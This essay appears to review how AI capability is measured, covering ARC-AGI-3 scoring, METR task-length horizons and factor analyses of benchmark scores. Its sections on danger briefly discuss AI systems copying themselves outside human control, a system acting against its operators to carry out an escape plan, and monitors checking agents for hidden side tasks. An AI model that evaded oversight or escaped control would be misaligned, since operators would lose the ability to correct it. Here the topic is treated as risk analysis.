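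ARC-AGI-3 replaced the static puzzles with small games in March 2026. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), players aren't told the rules, the controls or how to win, and have to work them out by trying things. Later levels combine what the earlier ones taught. The Foundation had ten members of the public try each game and kept only the games that at least two of them finished. Its claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means only that some people finished each one, and a typical person may not finish them all.

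The score measures action efficiency. If a strong but not exceptional human tester needs $h$ actions to complete a level and the AI system needs $a$, the system's score for the level is

$$S=\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2,$$

with a cap on the credit for beating the human. If the human figure is 10 actions, a system that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so a system that completes only the first three can score at most 6/15, or 40%.

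An action in a game is a unit of experience, so the action count is a stand-in for $E_T$ in Chollet's formula, but it covers only experience inside the game and omits everything the model saw in training. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that the scoring also doesn't count internal computation, so a system may reason for as long as it likes between moves.

### Results in 2026

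When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the best of the leading models, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. By July, Opus 5 had reached 30%. The following table combines ARC Prize's results up to November 20, 2026, with figures from the Foundation's December announcement, as reported in *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | ARC-AGI-3, best listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
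| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.5% | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 98.5% | 91.3% | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | – | 2.6% |

Scores on the older tests have also risen quickly. In December 2025 the best commercial model that ARC Prize had verified on ARC-AGI-2 scored 37.6%. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, comes within two points of the leaders on ARC-AGI-1 but scores close to zero on ARC-AGI-3. Working out a rule from examples that someone else has chosen may be quite a different ability from finding the rules by experiment.

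The two ARC-AGI-3 columns differ because of the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The "provider adapter" also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the earlier GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. With the adapter and maximum reasoning effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to still distinguish people from AI even after AI could finish the games.

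Comparisons that mix the two setups are misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the adapter to the older GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% with the standard harness. Letting GPT-5.6 retain its reasoning and condense its history tripled its scores with no change to the model, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

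### Objections and replies

The most serious problem for Chollet's approach is that no one knows how to count the priors and experience of a model trained on much of the internet. Such a model's ARC score therefore measures its skill but not how efficiently it learned. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde describes a small model trained from scratch in an hour and a half on little besides the puzzles. ARC Prize reports that another small system, CompressARC, reached about 20–34% with no earlier training or outside data. GPT-6.2 scores more than twice as high as Vakde's model but had vastly more experience, so by Chollet's formula it isn't obvious which of the two learns more efficiently.

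There is also direct evidence that models have been trained on ARC material. When the Foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model referred to the correct ARC colours for the numbers in a grid, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper, which lists Chollet as the benchmark's designer, acknowledges that such training probably inflated scores on the first two tests. A developer can have a model generate similar puzzles, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning, repeating this millions of times until little in the real test is unfamiliar.

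The Foundation responded by making the private games in ARC-AGI-3 harder than the public ones and different from them. It publishes no official scores on the public games, and to show why, it released a program that gets 100% on them by replaying human moves. Its official leaderboard is for systems that nobody has specially prepared for the test. These are reasonable defences against targeted training, but they don't solve the original problem, because a model may have learned a lot from other games and puzzles that happens to be useful in the private set, and counting actions doesn't measure how much.

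Computing power can raise scores as well. OpenAI's o3 model, which had trained on the public tasks, scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024, and a version using 172 times the computation scored 87.5%. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* attributes AI models' later success on the test to optimisation by AI companies. Chollet, quoted in Willison (2024), said o3 showed a real ability to adapt to novel tasks, which earlier GPT models lacked.

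The Foundation's other answer is to publish costs alongside scores. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots score against cost, on the principle that true intelligence means solving problems with minimal resources. AI still looks inefficient by that standard. Astra's 99.9% cost $18,817 for 55 private games, or about $342 a game, while the human testers received roughly $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. But cost and action efficiency are separate measures. A system can use a lot of computation and still need very little experience to learn, which is the kind of efficiency that Chollet's formula rewards.

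Finally, the tests may measure a narrow skill at grid puzzles. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that perception, not planning, governs performance on ARC-AGI-3. The Foundation had already addressed this concern when it launched the test. In one game, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% when researchers at Duke University supplied a custom harness, so the *ARC-AGI-3* paper concludes that the model could perceive the game well enough and lacked only a strategy. That conclusion holds only if the harness didn't also make the grid easier to interpret. In a second game, the score stayed at 0% with the same harness, which is good evidence that tricks for particular games don't transfer.

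Chollet and the Foundation also claim that the tests have tracked something important outside puzzles. Scores on ARC-AGI-1 barely rose while developers only made models larger, then jumped when they began training models to reason at length, before those models transformed programming. That is suggestive, but it's one episode that people picked out afterwards. GPT-5.6 Sol fits this claim poorly. It proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics, but scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard setup. ARC Prize itself says that the ARC-AGI-3 games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, unlike the real world, and that a perfect score wouldn't prove a system was an AGI.

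### What learning speed means for danger

Chollet's distinction between skill and the efficiency of learning new skills bears on safety testing before release, though his paper isn't about safety. In his scheme, a learner produces a "skill program", a frozen version of what it can do at a task at one moment. A safety test before release examines something close to that frozen version. The results should stay accurate for a good while if the system learns slowly, but a system that learns fast might acquire a dangerous skill after release if someone gives it a few technical papers and some practice.

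Two models might both solve 10% of the tasks in a test of attacks on industrial equipment, but after twenty worked examples, one might solve 12% and the other 70%. An ordinary test before release would rate them the same. A tester could detect the difference by supplying examples and measuring how much each score rises, but only for skills the tester thinks of teaching.

The system around a model can keep skills that the model would otherwise forget. GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage in the profile by Hendrycks and colleagues, and a skill that disappears at the end of a conversation seems less worrying. But Astra built its own tools for each game when ARC Prize let it write and run code, including persistent notes and small software libraries. People could save such files and pass them on to other users without changing the model's weights.

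The argument so far has no direct evidence behind it. The closest evidence is that unchanged models have scored much higher some time after their first test. GPT-5.6's tripled score is one example. NVIDIA (2026) reports a larger jump, from 30% for Claude Opus 5 alone to 100% inside NVIDIA's agent system, though the 100% is for the easier public games. Both gains came from better surrounding software, and neither involved a dangerous skill. They support the more modest conclusion that an early score can greatly understate what people will later get a model to do.

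Fast learning could also make some systems safer. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper notes that a system is less exposed to hazards in its surroundings if it needs fewer actions to understand them. If an agent takes over unfamiliar warehouse machinery, we would rather it learned the controls in three attempts than in thirty. This argument is also about accidents, and the games don't test it.

The case against giving learning speed much weight is strongest for misuse. Chollet grants that skill is the right thing to measure when someone only wants a task performed, and a criminal trying to break into a company's network wants only that. The harm to the company is the same whether the system has just learned the technique or has known it since training.

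There is some evidence that a model can be good at hacking without being an efficient learner. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, but according to Willison it scored 78.5% on the security benchmark ExploitBench. Even if we triple the first figure to allow for OpenAI's better settings, it would have been a mistake to take it as reassurance about hacking. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper argues that current reasoning models can automate a field when they know enough about it and their answers can be checked exactly during training. This may explain the result, as much of hacking fits that description because an attack either works or fails. A developer can therefore give a model this dangerous skill through training, as Chollet described, without making it an efficient learner. Testing before release should be able to find such a skill, since the model already has it.

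OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench, so learning and hacking ability rose together from GPT-5.6 to its successor. Two models can't settle whether learning speed predicts danger once we know a system's overall capability, and ExploitBench measures skill, not harm. ARC-AGI-3 may not help much in answering the question, because the leading models now score between 97% and 100% with the best setups, which leaves almost no room to compare how fast they learn. Faisal reports that the Foundation hopes to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, but the new test is supposed to measure the invention of new ideas.

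## The length of task a system can complete

An ARC-AGI-2 puzzle takes a person about five minutes, but much professional work takes days. A system can be good at every step of a long job and still fail to finish it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reported that AI agents often struggled more with stringing actions together than with the individual steps. METR therefore proposed rating systems by the length of task they can complete.

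Task length might deserve its own axis because a small gain in accuracy on each step can let a system finish much longer jobs. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from a mistake has an even chance of finishing a 69-step job. Raising its accuracy to 99.5% would barely change its score on a test of single steps, but it would double the length of job it has an even chance of finishing, to 138 steps.

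Real agents sometimes recover from mistakes, and they have become better at it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the METR paper that introduced the new measure, examined failed attempts by two OpenAI models. Repeating an action that had already failed accounted for 12 of 31 failures by GPT-4, but only 2 of 32 by the later o1.

### How METR measures a time horizon

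An agent's time horizon is the length of task that it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Length here means the time a human expert needs. METR works out the horizon in four steps:

1. Skilled professionals attempt each task against the clock. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that took one person 1 hour and another 4 hours counts as a 2-hour task.
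2. The agent attempts each task six to eight times. A program scores the attempts, each of which counts as a success or a failure, and reviewers check suspicious successes for cheating.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the agent's success rate against the logarithm of human time.
4. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR reads off an 80% horizon in the same way.

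The shortest tasks, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. One of the longer ones, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes about eight hours.

If $t$ is the human time for a task, the curve is

$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log_2 h-\log_2 t)}},$$

where $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ is how steeply success falls each time the task doubles in length. The following table gives invented results for an agent that made 60 attempts at each of six lengths.

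| Human time | Successes out of 60 | Success rate | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 53 | 88% | 86% |
| 30 minutes | 44 | 73% | 77% |
| 1 hour | 39 | 65% | 65% |
| 2 hours | 32 | 53% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 20 | 33% | 35% |
| 8 hours | 14 | 23% | 23% |

In the best-fitting curve, $h$ is about 2 hours and $\beta$ is about 0.6. An 80% chance of success requires $\beta\log_2(h/t)=\ln 4\approx 1.39$, so the task has to be 1.39/0.6, or about 2.3, doublings shorter than 2 hours. That makes the 80% horizon about 24 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap for real models, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) puts the gap at about two doublings. At the rate of progress Kwa and colleagues had measured, agents would need another 14 months to go from succeeding at a task half the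 time to succeeding 80% of the time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon describes how difficult a task is, though people often take it to mean that an agent can work unattended for two hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. How long people leave deployed agents running is a separate measurement.

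Repeating a task doesn't make it longer. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people or many copies of the agent could work on them in parallel. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

An agent's chance of success also varies between tasks near its horizon, rather than being 50% on each. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes on the original tasks. Of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. The time a task takes a person therefore leaves out much of what makes the task hard for an AI system.

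### The growth of time horizons

Kwa and colleagues reported that the horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025. It doubled about every seven months (207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days). They also saw signs that progress had sped up since 2024.

In January 2026 METR replaced the original 170 tasks with a set of 228, called Time Horizon 1.1. The estimated doubling time over the whole period stayed at about seven months. For models released since 2023 it fell from 165 days to 131, and for those released since 2024 it fell from 109 to 89. Part of that change came from the choice of tasks, which lowered the estimates for older models and raised those for recent ones.

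| Model | 50% horizon, original tasks | 50% horizon, Time Horizon 1.1 | 95% interval, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | 1.6–7.5 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | 117–480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | 170–729 minutes |

The new tasks also soon became inadequate for measuring the most capable models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally, because few of the tasks are that long and METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 that it rated at eight hours or more. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above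 16 hours were unreliable with that set of tasks.

On November 20, 2026, METR published an update with longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A working week is well over the old 16-hour limit, but the warning about that limit applied to the earlier set of tasks.

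The speed of growth is more certain than any individual model's horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person's time and another's would move every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3, and accounting for failed human attempts raised horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that ErnestScribbler did not test.

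Equal multiples of task length don't necessarily represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) estimates how difficult each of the 228 tasks was for AI systems from the pattern of successes and failures. Difficulty rose steadily with the time humans needed, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A regulator who saw the first jump on METR's chart could easily overestimate how much more a system could do.

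### Software tasks and other work

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, but the horizons differed widely. It expects them to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work, so a model's horizon for software is a poor estimate of its horizon for laboratory biology or financial fraud.

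The tasks are also cleaner than most real work. They are self-contained, the instructions are clear, and a program can check the answer. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the environment changes while the agent works. Agents did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but improved at about the same rate on messy and clean tasks. METR later found that performance dropped substantially when scoring covered the quality of the whole result and not just what a program could check.

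The November update included some tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research organisation, and none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

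Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that horizons on real work are drastically shorter than the benchmark implies. Naam used the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate that the best models had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on September 1, 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's central figure for work inside the company, which would make the internal horizon about 12 minutes. The comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because the 26.7 hours was converted from index scores rather than measured by METR, and because some of the internal tasks may have been impossible, an objection Naam discusses. Even if the true gap were ten times smaller, it would still be large, at about 13 times.

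A system's measured task length also depends on which people are timed. METR times professionals who are new to each project, like a new hire or a freelancer. On a small set of METR's own software problems, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and the agents' results fitted the contractors' times better. If those ratios held generally, an 8-hour horizon would correspond to only about half an hour to an hour and a half of work by someone who already knew the project.

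### Ngo's proposal and the one-month mark

In 2023, the researcher Richard Ngo proposed defining AGI relative to a period of human work. As Kwa and colleagues describe it, a "1-month AGI" outperforms most knowledgeable people given a month of working hours (about 167) to do the same task. Ngo thought such a system would have to be better than people at writing large software applications, founding start-ups and making scientific discoveries.

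Ngo's definition covers breadth and depth as well as length. Reaching a one-month horizon on METR's tasks is much easier than meeting that definition, because an AI system would only have to finish month-long software projects half the time. Kwa and colleagues distinguish the two, and they extrapolated the long-run trend to forecast a one-month software horizon around mid-2029. If GPT-6 Astra's horizon is 40 hours and the doubling time stays at 3.6 months, a model would reach a one-month horizon (167 hours) about seven and a half months after Astra, in 2027.

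Cotra wonders whether the concept of task length starts to break down at several weeks of work. A one-hour debugging job is almost impossible to divide, but a company can usually split a month-long project among several people. Under METR's rule about maths problems, a project that splits neatly into independent parts would count as several shorter tasks.

### Long tasks and danger

Kwa and colleagues chose the one-month mark partly with catastrophic harm in mind. They write that they can't rule out that a system able to do month-long tasks, even at 50% reliability, could cause such harm. This is a judgement, and they offer no data connecting horizons with incidents. Even if the two were correlated, the correlation might only reflect overall capability, which tracks horizons closely enough for Naam to estimate one from the other.

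One reason to take task length seriously is that some of the worst harms require long projects. Kwa and colleagues mention the autonomous development of biological or nuclear weapons, and AI systems that copy themselves and adapt outside human control. An attack on a power company also takes many steps, because the attacker has to find a way in, learn how the network is laid out, avoid detection and reach the control software. A system with a short horizon can help with each step, but an expert has to connect the steps and notice when one has gone wrong. An attacker with a long-horizon system could do without that expert.

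The argument is stronger for loss of control than for misuse. A criminal can make up for a system's short horizon by breaking the plan into pieces and checking each one. A system that acts against its operators usually has no one to do this, so it has to carry out the whole plan by itself. A short horizon on the relevant kind of task would therefore be some reassurance about an elaborate escape, but not about a single unauthorised action.

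People may also check the work less often when tasks are longer. A manager who reviews the result of every task has forty chances to catch a problem in forty one-hour tasks, but only one in a single forty-hour task. However, the manager can also check a long task partway through, and another model can monitor it. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes experiments in which one model reviewed an agent's actions for signs that it was pursuing a side task. The operator can therefore largely choose how often to check, although a system that usually finishes long jobs gives the operator a reason to check less often.

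The main argument against using task length to measure danger is that many long tasks are harmless and many harmful ones are short. An expert might spend a month converting an old accounting program to a new programming language without endangering anyone, but might need only ten seconds to delete a hospital's patient records. Even a system with a very short horizon can delete those records if it has access, and a longer horizon doesn't make that particular act more dangerous.

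METR's rule about repetition means that task length also doesn't measure scale. Writing a convincing fraudulent email might take a person ten minutes, so writing a hundred thousand of them counts as a ten-minute task. That is sensible for a measure of difficulty, but much of the harm in fraud comes from the number of victims.

The headline figure also uses a success rate that may not suit the harm being assessed. If the fitted curve for the invented agent with a 2-hour horizon held at the extremes, the agent would complete 25-hour tasks 10% of the time, but it would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about 36 seconds. A gang with hundreds of possible targets could do well with a 10% success rate, while a hospital that wants to avoid accidents might insist on 99%. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them accurately would take many more very short tasks and the results would depend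 heavily on choices of method.

An attacker with only one target can try again, but, as with the patchy system described earlier, retrying helps only where the agent's failures are random. Suppose an agent, much like GPT-5 near its horizon, always succeeds at a third of tasks, never succeeds at another third and succeeds half the time at the rest. Its overall success rate is 50%, and five attempts at each task would raise that to only 66%. If the agent instead had a 50% chance of succeeding at every task, five attempts would raise its success rate to 97%. Two agents with the same horizon could therefore pose quite different risks to a single well-defended company.

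## Whether the capability axes come apart in benchmark data

Breadth, speed of learning and task length are different concepts. But if models that improve on one always improve on the others by a corresponding amount, one score is enough to estimate the rest, and the separate scores add little information. Researchers can check this with tables of benchmark results, in which each row is a model and each column a test.

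### How factor analysis works

Psychologists have also asked, for more than a century, whether different mental abilities vary separately in people. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) recounts that in 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that scores on very different mental tests were all positively correlated, and proposed a single hidden variable, general intelligence, to explain this.

Factor analysis explains the correlations among many tests with a few hidden variables, called latent factors. If there is only one factor, the score of model $i$ on test $b$, in standard deviations from the average, is

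$$x_{ib}=\lambda_b\,g_i+e_{ib}.$$

Here $g_i$ is the model's score on the factor, $\lambda_b$ is the test's loading (how strongly the test correlates with the factor), and $e_{ib}$ is the part specific to that model on that test. The correlation between any two tests should then equal the product of their loadings.

Suppose a maths test and a science test each have a loading of 0.9 on the general factor, while a coding test and a computer-use test each have a loading of 0.8. A one-factor model predicts a correlation of 0.81 between maths and science and 0.64 between coding and computer use. If the second correlation is actually 0.84, coding and computer use share something that the general factor leaves out, and we may need a second factor.

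Principal component analysis is a close relative. The analyst finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much as possible of the remainder. If every pair among $K$ tests had the same correlation $r$, the first component's share of the variation would be

$$\frac{1+(K-1)\,r}{K},$$

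which comes to 81% for twelve tests with a correlation of 0.79. Random numbers also produce some large components by chance, so analysts often keep only the components that are larger than those in random data of the same shape. They call this parallel analysis.

### Evidence for a single dimension

AI models tend to rank in a similar order on different benchmarks. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as maths or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

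Factor analyses usually find one dominant factor. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. In *One Capability or Many?* (2026), Zhu studied 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve chosen benchmarks. The first component captured 79% of the variation, and parallel analysis kept only one factor.

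Four of Zhu's benchmarks imitate paid professional work or the use of tools over many steps, so they come closest to the long tasks that METR studies. They did not form a separate factor, and a plain average of a model's other eleven scores predicted 77% of the variation in these four.

The first component accounted for less of the variation in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, about half. That share depends on which tests and models are included, and Epoch AI also had to estimate many missing scores from similar cases. Half is still a large share, and it falls within the 40–60% that Krakauer gives as typical for human intelligence tests.

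### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Simple averages work only if every model has taken every test, and few have. Exam boards have a similar problem when they want to compare students who sat different papers. Their solution is item response theory, which estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the students at the same time. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied the same idea to AI, with whole benchmarks in place of exam questions. The expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

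$$\text{score}(m,b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}.$$

The score depends on the gap between a model's capability, $C_m$, and a benchmark's difficulty, $D_b$, multiplied by a slope, $\alpha_b$, that varies by benchmark. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, for example, WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same estimated difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes.

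| Model's capability | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

ARC-AGI sharply separates models whose ability is close to its difficulty, but it hardly distinguishes among models far above that level or among models far below it. WeirdML separates models less sharply but over a wider range of ability.

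A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores. Two models that share no test can still be compared through other models that took both of their tests. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible scores. The continuously updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch AI sets the index's arbitrary scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and scores every other model on that scale.

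The formula assumes that one number can describe a model's capability. Ho and colleagues say this isn't true, but they made the assumption to see how well the simplest version would work. Epoch AI also warns that a highly specialised model can get a low score despite being very capable in its own field.

According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, the general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so 34 had to be added to build a separate cyber index. The general index is therefore a guide to hacking risk only to the extent that hacking ability rises with skills such as maths and coding.

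The index predicts METR's time horizons well. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the horizon on about 60% of the models and checked it on the rest. The index accounted for 85% of the variation ($R^2=0.85$), compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks with enough data. Their line puts GPT-5's horizon at about three hours, between METR's two estimates. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* reports an even better fit for Anthropic's internal version of the index, with an $R^2$ above 0.99.

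### Why AI scores have no natural unit

Over time, the index climbs in a fairly straight line, while the time horizon in hours curves steeply upwards. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that these are essentially the same curve with the vertical axis stretched, and that neither axis measures capability itself.

Equal gains in test scores may not be equal gains in capability, because the last ten points on an exam may be much harder to get than the first ten. Item response theory puts models on a scale with equal steps, but those steps come from the S-shaped curve it assumes between capability and score. With a slope of 1, a rise from 27% to 50% is one unit of capability and a rise from 50% to 88% is two. Other S-shaped curves can fit benchmark data just as well and would space the models differently. Epoch AI says that, in theory, going from 100 to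 110 on the index should be as impressive as going from 140 to 150, but this follows from the curve Epoch AI chose rather than from any finding about the models.

Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 5 hours, and Opus 4.6 about 12. That gain of about 7 hours was larger than all the progress up to Opus 4.5, but it was only about 1.3 doublings, which would be six or seven points on the index at Epoch AI's original rate of five points per doubling. The data don't show whether hours or doublings better describe the advance.

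The models' ranking is more reliable than the distances between their scores. A regulator needs only the ranking to require extra tests for any model that scores above a chosen level. But the scores can't show that one model is twice as capable as another, let alone twice as dangerous.

The choice of unit can also mislead anyone who tests whether an axis adds information. Suppose a model's index score exactly determined its horizon, and harm was proportional to the horizon in hours, so that harm curved upward as the score rose. A straight-line forecast from the index would miss that curve, and adding the horizon would improve the forecast even though the horizon contained no new information. An analyst can avoid this mistake by allowing the forecast to curve before adding a second axis.

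### The confound of release date

Much of the agreement between benchmarks may come from comparing old models with new ones. METR's results, for example, go back to GPT-2. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. If two skills each correlated at 0.8 with release date and had nothing else in common, they would still correlate at 0.64 with each other.

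Krakauer tried to remove the effect of release date from the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks. For each benchmark, he fitted a straight line to the scores over time and kept only each model's distance above or below it. The first component's share dropped from 90% to 77%. Zhu made a similar adjustment, and the first factor's share of the variation common to the benchmarks fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The drop Zhu found is very uncertain, and its 95% interval includes zero. A dominant factor remained in both studies, so release date can't explain all of the agreement between benchmarks.

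Newer models are better partly because developers have learned how to build them, and Zhu notes that these adjustments, by subtracting the trend, remove that progress too.

Model size causes a similar problem among models whose developers publish it. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the dominant factor in a large public set of benchmark results was mostly a proxy for the number of weights in each model. When Kearns used a statistical model in which size influences several separate abilities, the dominant factor disappeared.

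Ho and colleagues did not adjust for date when they compared the index with time horizons, so some of their 85% may reflect only that later models do better on both. A company choosing between two models released in the same month can't use that trend to tell them apart, and may have to rely mostly on small differences in their profiles.

### Evidence for more than one dimension

The second component in Epoch AI's analysis gives high weights to tests in which a model operates a computer or carries out office tasks, and negative weights to tests of vision and very hard maths. Epoch AI nicknamed it "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all Anthropic's Claude models, while GPT-5 scored among the lowest. This component is the nearest thing in these data to a separate axis for long tasks, but its statistical significance was borderline under parallel analysis.

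Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that recent Claude models still did better on software benchmarks than their general index would predict. Their maths scores had nearly caught up, with Opus 4.6 and 4.7 within one point of their general scores. These comparisons can't show whether software skill is growing faster than maths skill overall, because Epoch AI's method scales both to grow at the same pace as the general index.

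Krakauer sees signs that a second factor grew when reasoning models arrived in late 2024. The first component's share of the variance on four benchmarks fell from 92% before then to 64% afterwards, but the later group had only four models. Krakauer also removed the general component from the larger set and found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He reads this as specialisation hidden beneath the general factor. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because when five tests have nearly equal weights in the component, the remainders of each model's scores must add up to about zero, which alone pushes the average correlation to around −0.25.

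Zhu ran a more useful test. He or she hid one benchmark at a time and predicted it from the others, using either their average or three factors. For the four work-related benchmarks, using three factors instead of the average raised the share of variation predicted from 77% to 81%. The gain was similar for the other eight benchmarks, so it wasn't specific to professional work. Three factors predicted better than the average in linear models but worse in decision-tree models, which were less accurate overall.

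A second or third dimension can carry a little information without being large enough to count as a factor. The number of factors also varies between studies. Zhu lists earlier studies that found three factors in 29 models and eight in 60, partly because they used different rules for when to stop adding factors.

### A model with four axes

In August 2026 a group of researchers extended the index from one ability to four. In their model, each benchmark draws on a weighted mix of the four abilities, so strength in one can make up for weakness in another. They named each ability after the benchmarks that depend on it most. They also included nine groups of people as test-takers, ranging from average adults to committees of experts.

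| Axis | Benchmarks that define it |
|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Abstract and visual puzzles, including ARC-AGI |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath and the biology and chemistry parts of WMDP |
| Agentic capabilities | Long jobs, including the Remote Labor Index and SWE-Bench Pro |
| Legacy question-answering | Older tests such as OpenBookQA and BoolQ |

The first and third axes roughly correspond to learning new rules and finishing long tasks. WMDP tests knowledge that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons, and its scores fall on the same axis as those of ordinary science tests. If this grouping is right, a model's general science scores reasonably indicate how much hazardous knowledge it has, though answering questions about a pathogen is much easier than making one.

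Four axes predicted scores left out of the fit much better than one did, by about 1,000 points (with an uncertainty of 33) on a standard measure of predictive accuracy. But some of that gain probably comes from including groups of people in the data. Most people find ARC-AGI's puzzles easy and do little better than chance on GPQA, while many models struggle with ARC-AGI and do well on GPQA, so no single ranking can fit both benchmarks. The result is good evidence that people and AI models differ along more than one axis, but weaker evidence that AI models differ from each other along four.

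The data are also sparse, with only 6% of the table filled in and about six scores for the average test-taker. Without extra assumptions, repeated runs of the analysis produced different axes. The researchers had to require that experts do at least as well as less skilled people on every axis, and to nudge each new release in a model family above the one before it. The second assumption builds in some of the steady improvement that one might want the data to show.

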